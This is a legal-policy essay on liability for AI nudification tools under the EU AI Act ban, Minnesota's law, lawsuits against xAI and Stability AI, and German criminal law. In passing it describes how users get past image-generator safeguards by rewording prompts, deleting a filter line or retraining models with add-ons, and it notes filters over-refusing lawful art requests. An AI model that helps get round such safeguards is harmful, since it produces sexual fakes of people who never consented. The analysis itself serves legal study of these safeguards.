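A great many image models could draw a naked person if nothing stopped them, so a ban on the ability alone would cover most of the industry. Article 5(1a) avoids this by making a provider liable in only two situations:

- generating such material is the system's intended purpose;
- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the provider designed or trained the system, a user can obtain it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

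In the second situation, a regulator must prove that the outcome was foreseeable and that the safeguards were inadequate. The preamble lists safeguards a provider might use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, automatically checking prompts and generated images, restricting how people may use the service, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. The plaintiffs in the California class action accuse xAI of neglecting largely the same precautions. They must also show that the precautions would have prevented their injuries, whereas a European regulator does not have to find a victim.

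The rule is narrower for those who use a system, whom the AI Act calls deployers. They break the ban only if they use the system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator to design posters does not break the ban, even if the software unexpectedly produces a nude. A deployer who gets round a good filter to make the forbidden material does.

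Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose, but that is probably too broad, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity. The man in the example could argue that he made the picture in his spare time for his own reasons. A regulator could reply that an attack on a colleague, posted publicly under her name, is not a purely personal matter. The question is unsettled, but criminal law is better suited than the ban to a case against one man. The preamble allows prosecution as long as nobody is punished twice for the same act.

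### Three services under the test

The AI service that the man used could be any of three kinds of business, and the outcome would be different for each.

The provider of a dedicated nudification site is liable regardless of how well its filters work, because undressing people is the site's intended purpose. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) describes such a site, where customers need only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and get the first few pictures free. Forbidding misuse in the site's terms would not protect the provider, because the AI Act also judges a system's purpose by the provider's advertising. That matters for apps like Crushmate, which was disguised as a chat companion in the app stores.

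According to the preamble, such a site can lawfully continue only if it distributes its system in a way that lets it reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A box that the man ticks to say he has permission doesn't prove that the colleague consented. The site would need something close to the identity checks that the CJEU required of Russmedia, with the same risk of forged documents. Adult performers who want pictures of themselves might accept this, but a site whose customers want pictures of people who haven't agreed would lose most of its business.

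If the man had used a general image generator with good filters, a regulator would start with foreseeability, because the provider does not intend the tool to make fake nudes. Foreseeability is easy to prove, since everyone in the industry knows that people ask for such pictures. The case would then depend on the safeguards. Koever notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for sexual pictures of real people but that users can get round the blocks. The blocks may still be adequate, because the preamble accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such pictures.

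If people ask an image generator for a fake nude of a real person 10,000 times a month and its filters stop 99% of the requests, it still produces 100 fakes a month. The women depicted might not agree that the provider "reliably" prevents fakes, which is the word the Article uses. A regulator would probably compare the figure with what competitors achieve, then look at how the provider dealt with the 100 failures. If a certain phrase gets past the filter every time, the outcome is reproducible and the provider has to close the gap. A single picture that nobody can obtain again probably does not count. Rewording a request is not a significant technical modification, so a provider must expect it. Retraining the model to remove its refusals is a different matter, discussed later with downloadable models.

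The third possibility is a general generator with weak filters, whose provider keeps receiving complaints. This provider is in nearly as bad a position as the nudification site. The complaints prove that fake nudes are foreseeable, and they are also the "reported misuse" that the provider has to correct. Deleting the pictures that people complain about would not be enough, because the service would go on making new ones. The provider must repair the filter or switch off the function. Koever points out that in a general system the ban applies only to the part that generates the forbidden content.

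A complaint therefore affects this company differently than a host. If the colleague reports the fake to the social network, the network must remove that picture and perhaps identical copies. Reporting the tool instead requires its provider to make similar requests less likely to succeed, whoever the next victim is. This statutory duty of care existed before she complained, but her complaint helps show that the provider breached it.

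### "Reasonable and adequate"

The AI Act does not define "reasonable and adequate", and the preamble is the closest thing to a definition. Critics of the wording have a point, because the Article refers to reliably preventing an outcome and the preamble only to sufficiently reducing its likelihood, and neither provides a number, a test method or a body that certifies filters. A preamble can help a court interpret an article but cannot change it. The "state of the art" also advances as the best companies improve, so a filter that was adequate in December 2026 may not be a year later.

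A fixed list of filters would have been clearer, but providers would install only what was on the list, and users would soon find a way around it. European product safety law has long relied on open-ended standards like this one, which technical norms and court decisions make more specific over time. The fines here are larger, so misjudging the standard in the meantime is more expensive for a company.

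On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies, which are open for public comment until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. They will supplement its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Companies have to comply for at least five weeks with only a draft to go by. Even the final version will not bind a court, since only the CJEU can settle what the words mean, but an authority would find it awkward to fine a company that had followed the Commission's advice. The final version would be most useful if it included a method for measuring failures, such as a set of known tricks that a filter must withstand.

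The EU ban may also limit lawful expression, because a provider that fears a fine will refuse more than it has to. For example, the software may refuse an art student's request for a nude in the style of a Renaissance painter. In the preamble, the legislators defend the ban as a justified limit on freedom of expression because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who have not consented. But filters are less precise than the law, and the AI Act has no penalty for refusing a lawful request.

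### Who enforces the ban, and what a breach costs

The European Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group made both the model and the system. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Grok on X meets both conditions. National market surveillance authorities, which also enforce product safety rules, supervise all other systems. In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy. According to Koever, it received more than 40 new staff positions for its work on the AI Act.

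For systems embedded in very large platforms, the preamble makes the platform's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the starting point. Vergnolle found that X's annual reports left Grok out, so regulators would have no assessment to start from in the case that did most to bring about the ban. The AI Office can still investigate by its own means, and if a national authority asks it to act, it must answer within four months.

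Most nudification sites belong to neither group. Many run on a model that somebody else made, so national authorities oversee them. When a site has no office in the EU, any of the 27 member states can act against it, but none is obviously in charge.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is *higher*, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is *lower*, as Jarovsky explains. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million a year could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which it might treat as a business expense. At €50 million, roughly the turnover limit for a medium-sized company, the maximum would be €3.5 million. The reduction exists to protect start-ups from ruin, and it makes little sense for a business whose purpose is illegal. The fine matters mainly to companies like X and Google. Against the sites, the power to take a system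 off the market matters more. Under EU market surveillance law, authorities can also have access to a website blocked when nothing else works.

None of this money goes to the colleague. The Commission says that individuals can complain to the authorities or enforce the bans directly in court, but the AI Act contains no claim for damages, so she would have to use national law. In some countries, including Germany, a person can claim compensation from someone who breaks a statute meant to protect people like her. The Act's preamble would support her claim there, because it states that the ban exists to protect women, children and other individuals. No court has yet decided such a claim, and even if she won, she would probably collect nothing from an anonymous company in another part of the world.

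### The sites that stayed online

Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, quotes Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the law, saying that Europe was now stopping the images "at source". But nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of the ban's first day, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The figure comes from research that Green members of the Parliament commissioned from Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to be unavailable operated under Estonian law.

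Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, also reports that nine of the biggest sites were still online and that most were accessible in at least two EU countries. This confirmation is not fully independent, because Benjamin Shultz, who co-wrote the article, also works on the subject for Agora. But anyone can check whether a website opens, so the number of sites still online is hard to dispute. Visit counts are less informative, because one person can visit many times and not every visit produces an image.

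A count on the first day measures how many sites obeyed voluntarily, not how well the law works. Companies that sell fake nudes of strangers were unlikely to close just because the ban took effect. If the Estonian site closed because of the ban, the ban works on companies that a regulator can visit, and the difficulty is enforcing it against the others. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared a ban without enforcement to a speed limit without cameras. Ireland's AI Office, which should be among the most important enforcers because Meta and Google have their European headquarters there, was five months old.

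The sites depend on other companies to reach their customers, and those companies are easier to find. The ban doesn't directly cover an app store that lists a nudification app or a search engine that links to a site, because neither places the tool on the market. The European Commission therefore used the Digital Services Act. On 2 December it formally requested information from Apple about its app store, from Google about its app store and search engine, and from Meta. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling violence against women and how they stop people, including children, from downloading illegal apps. A request for information is the mildest step the Commission can take. Still, once the tools are illegal, a store that knows it is offering one can no longer treat the decision to list it as a matter of taste.

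Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want to go further and give app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars their own due diligence duties. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites associated with fake pornography or similar material. They found 50, including 46 women, about one in six of the women members. Only eight of the 50 appeared in manipulated sexual images that were live on a site. Another 22 appeared on what they call gateway sites, where a page about a named politician shows her portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool.

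A gateway page can avoid the rules in this field because it only invites the visitor to make a fake himself. It contains no fake, so the politician has no intimate picture to have removed, and it offers no AI system, so the ban does not clearly apply. Shultz and colleagues recommend extending the ban to such sites. They also found that search indexes still held records of seized websites for 26 members, and propose that search engines automatically drop a whole domain once the authorities have seized it. That would take Google little effort and raise hardly any free-speech problem, since an authority has already acted against the site.

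### Did Europe need a new law?

Vergnolle doubts that it did, at least compared with the need to enforce the largest platforms' existing duties. Other laws also applied. Making a fake nude from a photograph uses personal data, which normally needs a legal ground that no nudification site has. On that basis, Italy's data protection authority blocked the well-known tool Clothoff in October 2025 from processing the data of people in Italy. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires every member state to make it a crime to produce and share sexual deepfakes without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm, though they have until June 2027 to comply.

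Before December, no EU rule banned companies outright from offering such a tool. The directive targets the person who makes and shares the picture, and a data protection authority has to examine how each company handles particular data. Shultz and colleagues, writing before the ban applied, criticised the existing rules for acting only after the harm, relying on victims to find and report the pictures, and reserving the strictest duties for the largest platforms even though most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. The ban answers the first criticism and partly answers the others.

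Vergnolle's argument is strongest on enforcement. The authorities that did little with the old rules will also apply the new one, and a clearer rule helps only if they use it. In January 2026, a regulator willing to use existing laws would have helped the colleague more than a better law eleven months later. But a national official who wants to block a nudification site can now make a much shorter argument for doing so, which may decide whether a small authority with many other tasks acts at all.

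### Marks that a host can read

A second AI Act deadline fell on the same day. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output "in a machine-readable format". The marks are there to make AI content detectable, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). New systems have had to comply since 2 August 2026, and the providers of older ones had until 2 December. The fine is up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, with the same reduction for smaller companies. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially change what the user put in, are exempt, but an editor that removes somebody's clothes doesn't qualify for either exemption.

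A mark can be information attached to the file or a pattern in the picture that people cannot see. Suppose the man's AI service adds one. When he uploads the fake, the social network's software detects the mark, which shows that a model made the picture, and a second program recognises nudity. The network then knows that it has received an artificial nude, posted under a woman's name from an account that may not be hers, and it can hold the picture until a moderator has looked at it. Without the mark, the network would know only that it had received a nude photograph, and it may receive thousands of those a day.

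The mark would help most after a complaint. It supports the colleague's claim that the picture is fake, so a European host can see more easily that the picture is illegal and has less excuse for delay. It would also help her with a search engine, which may ask for evidence that a result is false before removing it from searches for her name.

A mark identifying an image as AI-generated does not show whether the person depicted consented, and most AI images are lawful, so a host cannot delete every marked image. A host also does not learn of anything illegal just by reading the marks, so it keeps its safe harbour. The duty to mark images falls on AI providers, and ordinary hosts do not have to look for marks, although the Digital Services Act expects the very largest platforms to consider labelling deepfakes as one way of reducing their risks.

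The larger weakness is that a nudification site that ignores a ban backed by a €35 million fine is unlikely to add marks that would get its customers' uploads blocked. Taking a screenshot often removes information attached to a file, and Article 50(2) requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". Marks will therefore mostly identify pictures from law-abiding companies, whose filters should already have stopped the fakes. They are still useful when those filters fail, as with the 100 fakes a month that got past a good filter. A picture without a mark may be a real photograph or the output of a tool that doesn't add marks, so a host that treats a missing mark as proof that a nude is real would make the victim's position worse.

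### Minnesota's law and xAI's challenge

Minnesota's statute is a civil law, so a company that breaks it risks fines of up to $500,000 per violation but not prosecution. The law grew out of a bill that the state senate considered in 2025, which would have barred anyone who owned or controlled a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. The bill set the same maximum fine for each unlawful access, download or use. It would also have let the person in the picture sue, which the EU ban does not do.

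Minnesota penalises each violation, so seventy violations at the maximum rate would cost $35 million. At the height of the trend, Grok was making thousands of sexualised images an hour, though many showed people in bikinis and only some involved users in Minnesota. The small site with €2 million in turnover risks a €140,000 fine in Europe, but in theory it could owe Minnesota more than that for a single picture.

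xAI sued three days before the law took effect and asked the federal court in Minnesota to suspend it while the case went on. On 4 September 2026 Judge Donovan Frank refused. According to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, he held that the company had waited too long, since it had known about the law for three months before it sued.

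A company that wants a court to suspend a law before trial must show that it urgently needs protection from harm that a later judgment could not repair. American courts usually regard even a short loss of free speech as such harm, which should have helped xAI. But Frank thought that xAI's three-month delay weakened its claim of urgency, and that the court could deal with any damage to the business later if the law was unconstitutional. He found that the balance of the two sides' interests "weighs heavily in favor of the State". He called the harm from the technology undisputed and noted that the legislature had passed the law almost unanimously.

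The decision is a setback for xAI, but Frank has still to rule on the company's main argument, that the statute violates the First Amendment. xAI says the fines would force it to moderate more heavily and make it lose users and revenue. The US Justice Department filed a statement largely supporting its free-speech arguments and citing an executive order by President Trump against state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot override a state statute, as an act of Congress or a court ruling can, so the department's legal arguments matter more than the order. Its intervention is odd because it also prosecutes people under the Take It Down Act for publishing such pictures.

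Both sides have arguments on free speech. In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing real intimate pictures without consent, under the strictest test that American courts apply to limits on speech. A federal judge does not have to follow that decision, but it suggests that protecting people from sexual exposure can justify a carefully written law. xAI can reply that a ban on making pictures, unlike a ban on sharing them, covers images that only the user ever sees. The state's best answer is that the person in the picture cannot know or control whether it stays private. The California election laws failed in *Kohls* partly because they covered political satire, which a law about nudity is much less likely to restrict. The outcome may depend on whether the law takes a company's good filters into account. A rule that punished a careful provider for every failure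 would be much harder to defend than the European one.

Section 230 could also threaten Minnesota's law, because it overrides conflicting state laws, as it did California's. The reported reasons for Frank's decision do not depend on Section 230. As in the Grok lawsuits, the argument would depend on whether drawing the body makes the company at least partly the creator of the picture. Minnesota could also argue that its law is about offering a function, so a company can break it without publishing anything, as when the software returns a picture only to the man who asked for it. The women suing xAI over pictures on X cannot always make that argument. The EU does not have this problem, because it wrote both its safe harbours and its ban, and the ban applies to what a provider makes and offers, not to what it hosts.

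xAI does not appear to have appealed by early December 2026, so the law remains in force while the case continues. Against an anonymous site abroad, Minnesota's attorney general has even fewer means than a European regulator, since no state can order an app store in another country to do anything. The law will have most effect on companies with American offices and assets, and those are the ones that can afford to challenge it.

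## Stable Diffusion and the liability of those who release downloadable models

A provider that breaks the EU ban or Minnesota's law can repair its filter or switch the function off, but it loses that option once it publishes the model itself. A *downloadable model*, also called open-weight, is one that anyone can run on their own computer by copying its trained parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Stable Diffusion, which the London company Stability AI released in August 2022, is the best-known image model of this kind. In July 2026 three Tennessee teenagers who were already suing xAI added Stability AI to their case.

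### Before and after the download

Suppose the man in the invented example downloads an image model and makes the fake at home instead of using the AI service. No company receives his instruction or the colleague's photograph, so nobody can refuse the request, check the picture, close his account or report him. If the colleague complains to the model's developer, it will have no record of the picture and no way to stop him from making another. It can delete the model from its own page, but not from his hard disk. Runway, a company that worked on Stable Diffusion, deleted version 1.5 from the website Hugging Face in August 2024, long after other people had copied it.

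A developer can therefore protect people only before release. It can package the model with a filter that checks finished pictures, as Stability AI did with the first version, but the filter is a separate program that a user can switch off by editing a few lines of code. Limiting nudity in the training pictures works better, because a model trained on few pictures of naked bodies draws them badly. Users can still undo this safeguard by retraining the model, which takes far less time and money than building one. They often do so with a *LoRA*, a small add-on file trained on a modest set of pictures, perhaps of nudity in general or of one woman's face.

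Up to four parties may have had a part in the fake:

- The *developer* trains the original model and publishes it.
- The *adapter* retrains the model or makes an add-on for it, and shares the result.
- The *repository* stores the files for others to download. Hugging Face is the largest, and Civitai specialises in image models.
- The *operator* runs the model. This may be the man at his own computer, or a company that puts the model behind an app and sells the pictures. Such a company is an AI provider like those in the earlier cases.

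xAI's computers drew the Grok pictures, so much of the argument there is about whether drawing counts as creating. Stability AI's computers draw nothing for people who have downloaded its model. A plaintiff who wants to hold the developer liable has to argue that it released a dangerous product or helped a wrongdoer, and everyone who altered the file after release gives the developer somebody else to blame.

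### What the Tennessee plaintiffs allege

The amended complaint of 7 July 2026 added two plaintiffs, who blame Grok, and made Stability AI a defendant to the teenagers' claims. One sentence, quoted in Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), links Stability AI to those claims. It alleges that the app on the abuser's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". In March the teenagers had blamed Grok for the same pictures and suggested that the abuser reached it through a third party's app. Both accounts could be true if the app offered several models. The plaintiffs will probably need the app company's records to show which model generated which picture, because Stability AI has no such records.

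The plaintiffs make two main allegations about Stability AI's conduct. One, according to Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms acting for them, is that the company trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse material. The evidence is a December 2023 study by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Thiel examined LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to pictures that a German non-profit had gathered from the web with little checking. Since looking at such abuse images is usually illegal, he used software to pick out likely ones and compared them with databases of known abuse images. He found more than 3,000 suspected entries, many of which child-protection organisations confirmed.

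LAION took the dataset offline that month and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with more than 2,000 links removed. Stability AI said it had used only a filtered part of the original. Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing versions based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safeguards.

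The study is of limited use to the plaintiffs. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports their claim that Stability AI knew what was in the data when it released the first version. That release came sixteen months before the study, so they need other evidence of what the company knew in 2022. It is also uncertain how much the abuse images in the data contributed to the model's ability to generate such material. As Thiel acknowledged, a model that has learned to draw children and to draw sexual acts can combine the two without having seen an abuse image.

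The plaintiffs' other, stronger allegation is that Stability AI removed restrictions on sexual content because the restricted model was unpopular. In November 2022 the company said it had filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for version 2, partly to stop people from making abuse images. Some users called this censorship. The plaintiffs say the company then removed the restrictions, and their lawyer, Annika Martin, said: "They knew exactly how to rein this behavior in." Michigan Public cites research by scholars at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and other institutions, who found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content.

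In a design-defect or negligence case, a plaintiff usually has to point to a safer design that the company could have used. Stability AI had built one itself, with a stricter nudity filter, but it loosened the filter in December 2022. One reason it gave was that the filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people. A jury would have to decide how much worse a model should be at drawing people to make it harder to abuse. So far the company has responded publicly only in general terms, telling reporters that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong" and that it had "implemented robust safeguards".

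The plaintiffs must also deal with changes made to the model after its release. American courts often excuse a manufacturer when someone else has substantially altered its product, but in many states they don't if the alteration was foreseeable. The plaintiffs' lawyers seem to have had this in mind when they alleged that, without safeguards in the model itself, models able to draw explicit images "would foreseeably be used" to make abuse images. That was hard to deny by 2024, when nudification apps were in the news, but it was less obvious in August 2022, so much may depend on which version of the model the app used.

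They also have two federal claims. One is under Masha's Law, which lets people sue over certain child abuse crimes committed against them as minors. The other is for trafficking, and may fall within Section 230's exception. But a court would have to accept that publishing a model can amount to one of those crimes, or to knowingly profiting from a trafficking venture. Both are difficult arguments against a company that didn't know the abuser existed.

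The lawyers want to represent everyone in the United States who had pictures of them as minors turned into sexual ones through apps built on Stability AI's models, with a separate class for Grok. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claims against Stability AI. In the other California class action, which women brought over Grok's pictures, a judge refused in September to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

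The closest ruling on a developer's responsibility for what others do with Stable Diffusion comes from copyright. In August 2024, a California federal court let artists proceed with a claim that Stability AI had induced its users to infringe. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), comments by the company's chief executive could plausibly show intent to induce infringement, though only the evidence would settle it. The Supreme Court's 2026 *Cox* ruling has since confirmed that knowledge of infringement alone is not enough for liability. Midjourney, an image service, is relying on *Cox* against several film studios, which argue, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, that a company can still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement. The same reasoning would help a victim against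 someone who adapts a model and advertises it for undressing women, but not much against the developer of a general model.

A new EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes anyone who substantially modifies a product liable as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist or a university, but probably not a company that sells licences to large customers, as Stability AI does. Under the directive, the colleague could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury, but not for humiliation alone.

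### Could a developer be a criminal in Germany?

Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) asked in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* whether the people who publish a model commit a crime when a user makes child abuse images with it. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed the same hypothetical cases, then resolved their disagreements. In the basic case, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and makes realistic abuse images at home.

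Under German law, the user is the main offender. The person legally responsible for the model, such as a company's head, a researcher or an independent programmer, may be guilty of aiding the user, but companies themselves are not criminally liable. The offence requires intent, so carelessness is not enough. Intent includes *conditional intent*, where someone sees a crime as a real possibility and accepts it.

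Whether a developer accepted the risk depends mostly on the safeguards. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think a conviction is unlikely if state-of-the-art measures had reduced the risk to a tolerable level, while missing or outdated measures may show that the developer accepted it. A stated purpose of making nudity also counts against the developer, and making a model for child abuse images leaves no doubt that she accepted the risk. Technical expertise counts against her too, because an expert cannot easily claim she trusted that nobody would misuse the model.

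On contribution, they hold that liability shifts mainly to whoever modified the model last, since the original developer is further from the user's crime. The original developer could still be liable, because anyone whose work enabled the misuse might have aided it. Storing the files abroad gives no immunity, because German law applies where the user acts in Germany and, for child abuse material, can also apply to acts by foreigners abroad. Enforcement will probably be narrower than the law allows, since German police still need to find and arrest a developer who lives elsewhere.

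Their most surprising conclusion is that a clause forbidding users to make child abuse images does not protect the developer, and may help the prosecution by proving that she "foresaw—and accepted!" the risk. The clause does show that she foresaw the risk, but this adds little to the prosecution's case, because nobody who publishes an image model in 2026 can plausibly claim never to have thought of it. It does not follow that she accepted the risk. Her ban is some evidence that she did not, even if she doubts that everyone will obey it. If the clause by itself proved acceptance, a careful developer would be better off leaving it out.

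German case law on everyday professional help also points the other way. The Federal Court of Justice has held that a helper who only thinks a crime is possible is usually not an accomplice, unless he recognised a risk so high that he was in effect supporting somebody clearly inclined to commit it. Releasing a general image model with millions of users would rarely meet that standard. But the clause does become damaging when combined with other facts. If someone strips out a model's filter, retrains it on pornography and then writes "no minors" on the download page, the warning shows that he knew what he had made possible.

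They also argue that the safeguards must be state of the art when the user *downloads* the model, not when the developer published it. This may affect developers more, because a researcher who put a model in a permanent archive in 2022 might then be at risk in 2026 without having done anything since. A defence lawyer would reply that intent must exist at the time of the act, and that the researcher acted in 2022. The rule makes sense for a company that still offers an old version on its own page and could take it down, but not for copies that strangers have put elsewhere.

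They know of no pending criminal case against an AI provider, but they recall a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers could reach child abuse material through its online service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

The colleague is an adult, so this offence would not cover her picture. Similar questions about aiding will arise for fakes of adults when member states criminalise them under the 2024 directive on violence against women.

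A warning in the terms matters more under the AI Act, because foreseeable misuse counts there even if nobody accepted it. The ban also applies to free and open-source systems, but not to a developer whose users can get the forbidden pictures only by making significant technical changes. Deleting the line of code that calls a filter is hardly significant, but retraining a model on hundreds of nudes probably is. If a third party retrains the model and shares the result, the user changes nothing, and the version made for nudity is the third party's.

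### Is a repository a host?

When someone uploads a model they have adapted, the repository stores it at a user's request. The Digital Services Act's hosting safe harbour therefore protects the repository for other people's models, unless it plays an active role. If the repository also lets visitors run a model on its own servers, it is an AI provider for the pictures they make.

It is harder to decide when a model file is itself illegal. A moderator can usually recognise an abuse image, which is illegal wherever it is, but can't tell what a model does by opening its file, which is a long list of numbers. The Digital Services Act's definition of illegal content covers information that is unlawful "in relation to an activity", which could include supplying a banned tool. But the AI Act bans systems, and it distinguishes a system from a bare model, which still needs something like an interface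 before anyone can use it. Someone who adapts a model could therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover their file because it is only a model.

A notice about a model may not make its illegality clear enough for the repository to count as knowing about it. The page around the file will often matter more than the file. If the description promises to undress any woman, or the sample pictures show a named person naked, a diligent host can see the illegality without much examination. The possibility that somebody might misuse a general model does not meet the standard. A LoRA trained to reproduce the colleague's face is probably also personal data about her, so she could rely on data protection law and perhaps on *Russmedia*.

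American repositories are safer because the person who adapts a model supplies the file, and Section 230 has protected Google against claims over other people's apps in its Play store. Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, where the first test may be EVOX Productions' suit against Hugging Face, Stability AI, Runway and the art site DeviantArt over about 104,000 licensed car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports that those three asked the court on 12 October to dismiss the case, arguing that the training was fair use, that the claims came too late and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look".

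Payment companies have had more effect than courts. In May 2025 Civitai's card processor stopped serving it, and in the same month Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models made to imitate real people. 404 Media reported that summer that users had moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. A card company can act quickly because it doesn't have to prove that anything is illegal, but it can also cut off lawful adult artists, who have no right of appeal. Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* describes an investigation by the journalist Adrija Bose and the Indian group Tattle that traced nudification businesses through Western repositories, Chinese software, European servers and local payment agents. The payment agents are a better target than the files, because a business can replace a deleted copy of its software for free but still has to collect its customers' money.

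### Should developers answer for what others build?

Researchers need downloadable models to find out how image generators work, to repeat each other's experiments and to build software that detects fakes. A hospital or a newspaper can run one without sending its pictures to an outside company. Small firms can build products on them without paying one of the few companies that can afford to train large models. A broad liability rule would favour those few companies because they can pay for lawyers and moderators. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues accept that current German law may unintentionally criminalise researchers who share their work, but they still advise providers to prefer hosting models themselves.

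Hosting a model does not help prevent abuse if the company ignores what it can see. xAI had every technical means of control that Stability AI lacks. The plaintiffs in the same lawsuit allege that one man used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual pictures of his stepdaughter from a photograph taken when she was eleven, and that xAI reported him once.

One argument against open release is that the developer cannot undo a mistake. A hosted service can close a gap in its safeguards within a day, whereas people still use the first versions of Stable Diffusion four years later. The developer of an open model also saves the cost of moderation, while the people depicted in the images bear the consequences.

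The arguments on both sides are weaker if each party is liable only for what it controlled. A developer chooses the training data and can test before release whether the model draws sexual pictures of real people or children, so it can fairly be held liable for skipping those steps. It is much less responsible if someone adapting the model later works to undo them. An adapter who sells nude images made from strangers' photographs deserves no such leniency, and a repository can reasonably wait for a clear complaint before acting. This rule would leave some victims able to sue only the man who made the fake, especially when he retrained a carefully developed model himself. Making the developer pay in that case would compensate the victim, but it would hardly make the next fake less likely, because the model is already public.

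## Proposed duties of care and proposed liability shields for AI providers

No general law yet makes each company in the chain liable for what it controlled. American courts have created part of such a rule through product liability law, and legislators in Washington and London want to enact more of it. The White House and some policy researchers would rather protect AI developers from claims over what other people do with their models.

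### What American courts already accept

Two Supreme Court decisions make it hard to sue a company for aiding its customers' wrongdoing. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of Nawras Alassaf, who was killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law on aiding terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group was recruiting on their services and did too little to remove it. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies because aiding a wrong requires culpable participation in it, and their algorithms had treated the group's videos like everyone else's. It also found that the companies had no duty to cut off customers who were using their services illegally. Justice Clarence Thomas worried that a looser rule would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods.

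In *Cox v. Sony*, the 2026 copyright case, the Court likewise held that knowing about its customers' piracy was not enough to make an internet provider liable. Neither case was about AI, but a general image service would cite both if the colleague sued it for helping the man.

Both decisions concern liability for someone else's wrong. In negligence and product liability, the plaintiff sues over the company's own conduct, so she need not prove that it intended harm. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* involved such claims against an AI provider. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such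 as a lack of age checks, rather than ideas or expression in the conversations. She reasoned that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control it. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

The distinction between an app and its ideas draws on older case law. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit held that a mushroom encyclopedia was not a product, in a case brought by two readers who relied on it, ate the wrong mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The colleague's complaint that an image editor has no check for nudity concerns a product, while a complaint that a chatbot wrote a false story about her would be much closer to the encyclopedia case.

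Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. In *Garcia*, the user was also the victim. Most states also let bystanders sue over a dangerous product, but causation is harder to prove when a user injures the bystander on purpose.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would put the product theory into federal law. Their AI LEAD Act, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), gives anyone harmed by an AI system four ways to win against its developer:

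- the developer designed the system carelessly;
- it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings;
- it made an express promise about the system that turned out to be false;
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", even if the developer took every care.

The last is the most useful to the colleague because the man's misuse was foreseeable. Warnings would not help her, since he knew what he was doing. The definition of harm includes reputational injury and emotional distress, which are most of what she suffered.

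A plaintiff who sues over a careless design must prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". It is unclear whether she must also prove this under the last route, because the drafters attached the requirement to the first route but described it in the language of the last. This matters little for fake nudes, since she can cite the filters that competitors use.

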